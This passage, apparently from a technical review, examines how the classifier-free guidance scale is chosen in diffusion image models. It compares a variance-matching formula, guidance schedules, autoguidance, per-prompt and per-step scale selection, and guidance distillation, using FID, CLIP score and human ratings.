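The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.96 and the median difference is 12%, which is impressive for a formula that does not use the published values. But rank correlation only compares the order of the models, which is easier to get right when the scales range as widely as 1 to 7.5. The individual errors matter more to a developer choosing between 3.5 and 4.5. If the published scales are right, the formula is 18% too low for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 18% too high for FLUX.2.

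They may not be. The developers probably picked most of them by eye, so the agreement suggests that the formula predicts what developers like. If developers tend to like slightly too much contrast, a formula that reproduces their choices will also give scales that produce too much contrast. The blind vote on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is better evidence, since raters preferred 4.14 to both 1.6 and 2.4, but it didn't test a constant scale above 4.14.

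Selection may also have made the result look somewhat better than it is. Backour and colleagues tried three ways of combining the noise levels into one scale and kept the one that came closest to the published values. The other two had median errors of 19% and 24%. This is a small worry, because the method they kept is also the simplest of the three.

The formula fails badly on EDM2-XXL, one of NVIDIA's ImageNet models. NVIDIA chose scales of 1.20 for classifier-free guidance and 2.05 for autoguidance by minimising FID, while the formula gives 5.73 and 9.45. Backour and colleagues attribute the gap to FID, which needn't agree with people's preferences, but no one has asked raters about the images made at the formula's scales. Their explanation is plausible for classifier-free guidance, because precision rose at the higher scale while recall fell, as one would expect from strong guidance.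 It is harder to believe for autoguidance, where FID rose from 4.41 to 30.20 and precision fell from 0.751 to 0.432, so most of the generated images no longer lay among the real ones.

### What the formula leaves out

Restoring the variance isn't enough on its own. When Backour and colleagues restored it by adding random noise to the unguided predictions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FID worsened from 21.20 to 31.68. Guidance works better because it adds variance along the difference between the two predictions. Their explanation is that each prediction contains a random error left over from training, and that these errors point in the directions in which the clean image is still uncertain. Guidance enlarges the difference between the errors until it is about as large as that uncertainty.

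The negative solution of the quadratic allows a test of this explanation. If only the variance matters, pushing the weaker model away from the stronger one should also work. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons images. Pushing either model away from the other improved both FID and FD-DINOv2, while every blend of the two was worse than either model alone. The researchers don't know why some other pairs of models don't behave this way.

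With classifier-free guidance, only the positive solution works. Backour and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers the errors in the two predictions but not the information in the prompt, which may have other effects, such as pushing images towards prompt alignment. This omission matters a lot to text-to-image developers, who use guidance mainly to make images match their prompts.

The formula also has no term for the variety of images per prompt or for the shares of different groups of people in them. Its target depends on the photographs used for calibration. Backour and colleagues cropped theirs to 480 × 480 pixels because enlarging them would have blurred them and artificially lowered V. Someone who wants watercolours would need to calibrate with watercolours, and might get a different scale.

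### Guidance at some noise levels only

A single scale must work for every step, from almost pure noise to a nearly finished picture. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, largely unnecessary at low ones and useful only in between. Restricting guidance to the middle noise levels improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40. It also saves time because the sampler can skip the unconditional pass in the other steps.

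Backour and colleagues found the same pattern in a small ImageNet model by turning guidance on in one range of noise levels at a time. Guidance made FID worse at high noise, where the two predictions differed mainly because only one had the label. It improved FID by 4% to 10% at lower noise, where the predictions differed mainly because of the network's errors.

A gentler option is to start with little guidance and increase it. Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, compared six shapes of schedule on CIFAR-10. Rising schedules had a better trade-off between FID and Inception Score than a constant scale, and falling ones had a worse one. Their linear schedule, with w = 1 meaning no guidance, is

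w at a given moment = 1 + 2 × (w̄ − 1) × share of sampling completed

where w̄ is the constant scale it replaces. For w̄ = 7.5, the scale rises from 1 to 14. The factor of 2 keeps the total amount of guidance the same, which makes the comparison fairer.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rising schedules improved FID by 2.71 points and CLIP score by 0.004 compared with constant guidance at the default scale. At low CLIP scores, however, constant guidance had the better FID. Wang and colleagues showed people pairs of nine-image mosaics. Over 60% found the rising-schedule images more realistic and a better match to the prompt, and about 80% found them more varied.

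### A better curve or just a lower scale

Backour and colleagues tested several schedules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. TV-CFG raises the scale towards the middle of sampling, then lowers it. The interval, linear and TV-CFG schedules all use the published scale of 4.5 as their base.

| Setting | Mean w | FID | FD-DINOv2 | CLIP score | Rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 4.5 | 4.50 | 20.58 | 242.4 | 0.2715 | not included |
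| Constant, 4.14 | 4.14 | 20.15 | 240.0 | 0.2713 | 1048 ± 36 |
| Interval | 4.02 | 15.80 | 222.9 | 0.2687 | 992 ± 35 |
| Linear | 3.28 | 13.91 | 213.5 | 0.2673 | 959 ± 40 |
| TV-CFG | 4.82 | 19.88 | 237.1 | 0.2713 | 1054 ± 39 |
| Variance-matched schedule | 7.82 | 20.13 | 224.0 | 0.2749 | 1088 ± 43 |

The linear schedule lowers FID from 20.58 to 13.91, but it also lowers CLIP score from 0.2715 to 0.2673. Its mean scale is only 3.28, and a lower constant scale would also have lowered both figures.

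Comparing FID at the same CLIP score separates the two effects. In the sweep of constant scales, w = 1.6 gave a CLIP score of 0.2613 and an FID of 13.40, and w = 2.4 gave 0.2680 and 15.60. Linear interpolation between those points gives an FID of about 15.4 at a CLIP score of 0.2673, though the true value is probably a little lower because the curve bends. So about 5 of the 6.7 points could have come from lowering the constant scale, and the schedule itself contributed 1.5 at most.

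FD-DINOv2 gives stronger evidence for the linear schedule, which scored 213.5, while the best constant scale in the sweep scored a worse 227.1. The variance-matched schedule has a higher CLIP score than any constant scale, the best of which reached 0.2740 at w = 11.5. Its FID is also about three points better than the FID at that scale.

This comparison needs CLIP scores with enough decimals. Malarz and colleagues proposed β-CFG, which normalises the guidance and makes it rise and fall along a smooth curve. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at w = 7.5, it improved FID from 18.98 to 17.99 with the CLIP score unchanged at 0.319. Ordinary guidance at w = 5, however, had an FID of 16.16 and a CLIP score of 0.318. In this range, a change of 0.001 in CLIP score corresponds to nearly three points of FID, so rounding could hide a drop in CLIP score large enough to account for β-CFG's whole improvement. β-CFG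 at w = 9 also had almost exactly the same FID and CLIP score as ordinary guidance at w = 7.5, as one would expect if it were mostly a weaker form of ordinary guidance.

A better curve doesn't guarantee that people will like the images more. The linear schedule had the lowest FID in the table and the lowest rating. This seems to contradict the vote by Wang and colleagues, but their schedules kept the total guidance constant, and their raters saw nine images at a time and could notice variety. The variance-matched schedule had the highest rating, but it won exactly half of its 75 direct comparisons with the constant 4.14, so there is little evidence that people can tell the calculated schedule from the calculated constant.

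### Autoguidance

The unconditional prediction differs from the conditional one in two ways. It lacks the prompt, and it is usually less accurate, because the network spends only a small share of its training on it. Autoguidance keeps only the second difference. It replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a weaker copy of the model, such as a smaller or less trained version, and gives both the same prompt:

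guided = weaker + w × (stronger − weaker)

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, which introduced the method, explains it as error correction.

This 2024 paper argues that a weaker version of a model makes similar but larger errors in the same places, so moving away from it should reduce the stronger model's errors. In a controlled test, the researchers damaged a good model to two different degrees and guided the less damaged version with the more damaged one. At w = 2.25, the FID returned to the undamaged model's 2.55.

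Backour and colleagues dispute the explanation. They measured the errors of one of NVIDIA's ImageNet models and of the smaller model that guides it. The smaller model repeated only about 60% of the larger one's error. The guided prediction was most accurate at w = 0.75, which blends the two models' predictions, while FID was best at 1.7. At 1.7, the images were better than without guidance, even though the prediction was more than twice as far from the best available estimate.

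Autoguidance still requires choosing a scale, and the right choice depends on the pair of models. In Backour and colleagues' tests, guiding a model with a late checkpoint from its own training run required a scale up to about twice as high as guiding it with a separately trained model. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids the second model by running the same network again with dropout switched on, which disables random parts of it. Because both predictions in autoguidance use the prompt, there is no direct reason for a higher scale to improve prompt alignment, and a curve of CLIP score against FID may look quite different from the usual one.

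### A scale for each prompt

A prompt like "a white car" probably needs less guidance than one that lists fruit in a silver bowl. *Prompt-Aware Classifier Free Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Zhang and Li, 2025) gives examples of two such prompts on Stable Diffusion XL, for which the best scales were 3.0 and 8.0, respectively, compared with the paper's default of 5.0.

To find the scale automatically, they generated images for many prompts at several scales and scored them with KID, CLIP score, ImageReward, and precision and recall. They then trained a small network to predict these scores from the prompt and the scale. For a new prompt, the program picks the scale with the highest value of

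weighted sum of predicted scores − α × (w − usual scale)²

The last term penalises scales far from the usual one, and α sets how strongly.

On 3,000 COCO captions, FID improved from 31.04 with the fixed scale to 30.74, and CLIP score rose from 0.31 to 0.33. The FID gain is small enough to be noise. The CLIP gain is surprisingly large, since going from no guidance to the default scale had added only 0.04. But CLIP score was also one of the training targets, so it is the measure most likely to overstate the improvement. When Zhang and Li trained the network on KID and CLIP score alone, FID was 31.81, worse than with the fixed scale, and CLIP score didn't improve. They didn't report the average of the chosen scales or compare the method with other fixed scales, so some of the gain may come from a different average scale.

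### A scale for each step

In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025) choose the scale separately at each step. The sampler runs the network with and without the prompt as usual, then combines the two predictions at several candidate scales. Small evaluator networks score each result, and the sampler continues with the best one. The evaluators work directly on the noisy compressed image, which adds about 1% to the computation, whereas decoding every candidate into pixels first would add about 400%.

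One evaluator is a CLIP model retrained on noisy images, which judges prompt alignment. The others, which started from that same CLIP model, judge realism, human preference, lettering or the number of objects. An evaluator gets more weight when its score has just changed:

weight = (score now − score at the previous step) / score at the previous step

On a model similar to Stable Diffusion, using the alignment and realism evaluators together improved prompt alignment and lowered FID from 25.6 to 24.8. Papalampidi and colleagues then averaged the chosen schedules over all prompts and applied the average to every prompt. This kept most of the alignment gain, but FID rose to 26.8, so adapting to the individual image seems to matter.

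They also tried the method on Imagen 3, a later Google model. Raters preferred the method's images to those made with the default guidance in 53.6% and 53.8% of comparisons on two general sets of prompts, and in 55.5% on prompts that ask for lettering. These gains are modest, but the chosen scales made sense. Simple or artistic prompts got little guidance, and prompts with lettering got a lot, especially towards the end of sampling. Prompts about numbers of objects got less guidance at the start.

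Interval guidance won only 27.9% of comparisons with the default on the first set and 19.6% on lettering when tested on Imagen 3. Papalampidi and colleagues conclude that fixed schedules don't carry over between models. However, they reused the schedule from the smaller model, and an interval tuned for Imagen 3 might have done better.

### Whether CLIP-based selection brings the old pressure back

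A sweep judged by CLIP score favours high scales, and a program that uses CLIP to set the scale for each prompt or step could favour them every time. Experiments by Papalampidi and colleagues give direct evidence of this. On the smaller model, the alignment evaluator consistently selected high scales, and using it alone worsened FID from 25.6 to 26.4. When the realism evaluator was added, a fixed weighting still mostly followed the alignment evaluator, and only the changing weights limited its influence.

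On Imagen 3, the realism evaluator didn't work well enough, so the researchers replaced it with the one trained on human preferences. That may be a weaker check on high scales, because several human preference models also favour them. The raters' votes show that the system wasn't merely raising its own scores, but they can't reveal a loss of variety. The researchers also didn't measure colour or the shares of men and women.

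Choosing the scale at every step also gives CLIP more influence than choosing it once. With ten candidate scales and 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible schedules, compared with 13 options in an ordinary sweep. CLIP still has much less control than in the CLIP guidance tested with GLIDE, because choosing a scale only moves the image back and forth along the difference between two predictions.

Choosing the scale by prompt or step also complicates the other checks. If the program picks a higher scale for "a CEO" than for "a nurse", testing for stereotypes at one fixed scale doesn't show what users will see. The developer has to test the complete system and record which scales it chose. Rerunning the same prompts at the average of those scales would show how much varying the scale affects the results.

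### Guidance trained into the model

Developers can halve the compute needed for sampling by removing the second pass that guidance needs at each step. *SCALE* (Hur, Lee et al., 2026) describes two main ways to remove it. In guidance distillation, a new network learns to reproduce an existing model's guided output with a single pass. Guidance-free training doesn't need an existing model and trains the network directly on real images.

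Guidance-free training relies on rearranging the guidance formula:

conditional = (1/w) × guided + (1 − 1/w) × unconditional

For the pixel with an unconditional estimate of 0.20 and a conditional one of 0.30, the guided value at w = 7.5 was 0.95. Putting that value into this formula gives back the conditional estimate, 0.95/7.5 + 0.20 × 6.5/7.5 = 0.30. During training, the program uses the network's output in place of the guided value, mixes it with the unconditional estimate in these proportions, and compares the mixture with the true noise. To make the mixture match the noise, the network has to learn to output the guided value.

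Hur and colleagues compared such models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, all with an effective scale of 7.5. Their method, SCALE, adds a second kind of guidance that pushes images away from the model's typical output. Lower values of a second setting, α, make this guidance stronger.

| Model, one pass per step | FID | CLIP score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, no guidance | 22.47 | 0.252 | 18.90 |
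| Guidance distillation | 15.12 | 0.314 | 20.56 |
| Guidance-free training | 12.50 | 0.321 | 20.50 |
| SCALE, α = 0.8 | 12.83 | 0.324 | 20.58 |
| SCALE, α = 0.25 | 16.52 | 0.324 | 20.73 |

A single pass can evidently achieve most of what two passes do. But a developer still has to choose a strength, and SCALE adds a second choice. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.25 raises PickScore and worsens FID without changing CLIP score, so the developer again has to decide which measure to rely on.

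Whether users can still change the scale depends on how the developer trained the model. SCALE takes both strengths as inputs and trains on many values of each, so users can adjust them. If the developer trains for only one value, users can't change it. For a model without an adjustable scale, such as XL Turbo, the developer needs to run the sweep and the checks for colour, variety and stereotypes before distillation, because correcting the scale afterwards requires retraining. Corrections such as APG can't be applied in a single pass either, because they work on the difference between two predictions. A user who finds the pictures too saturated can edit them one by one or switch to another model.
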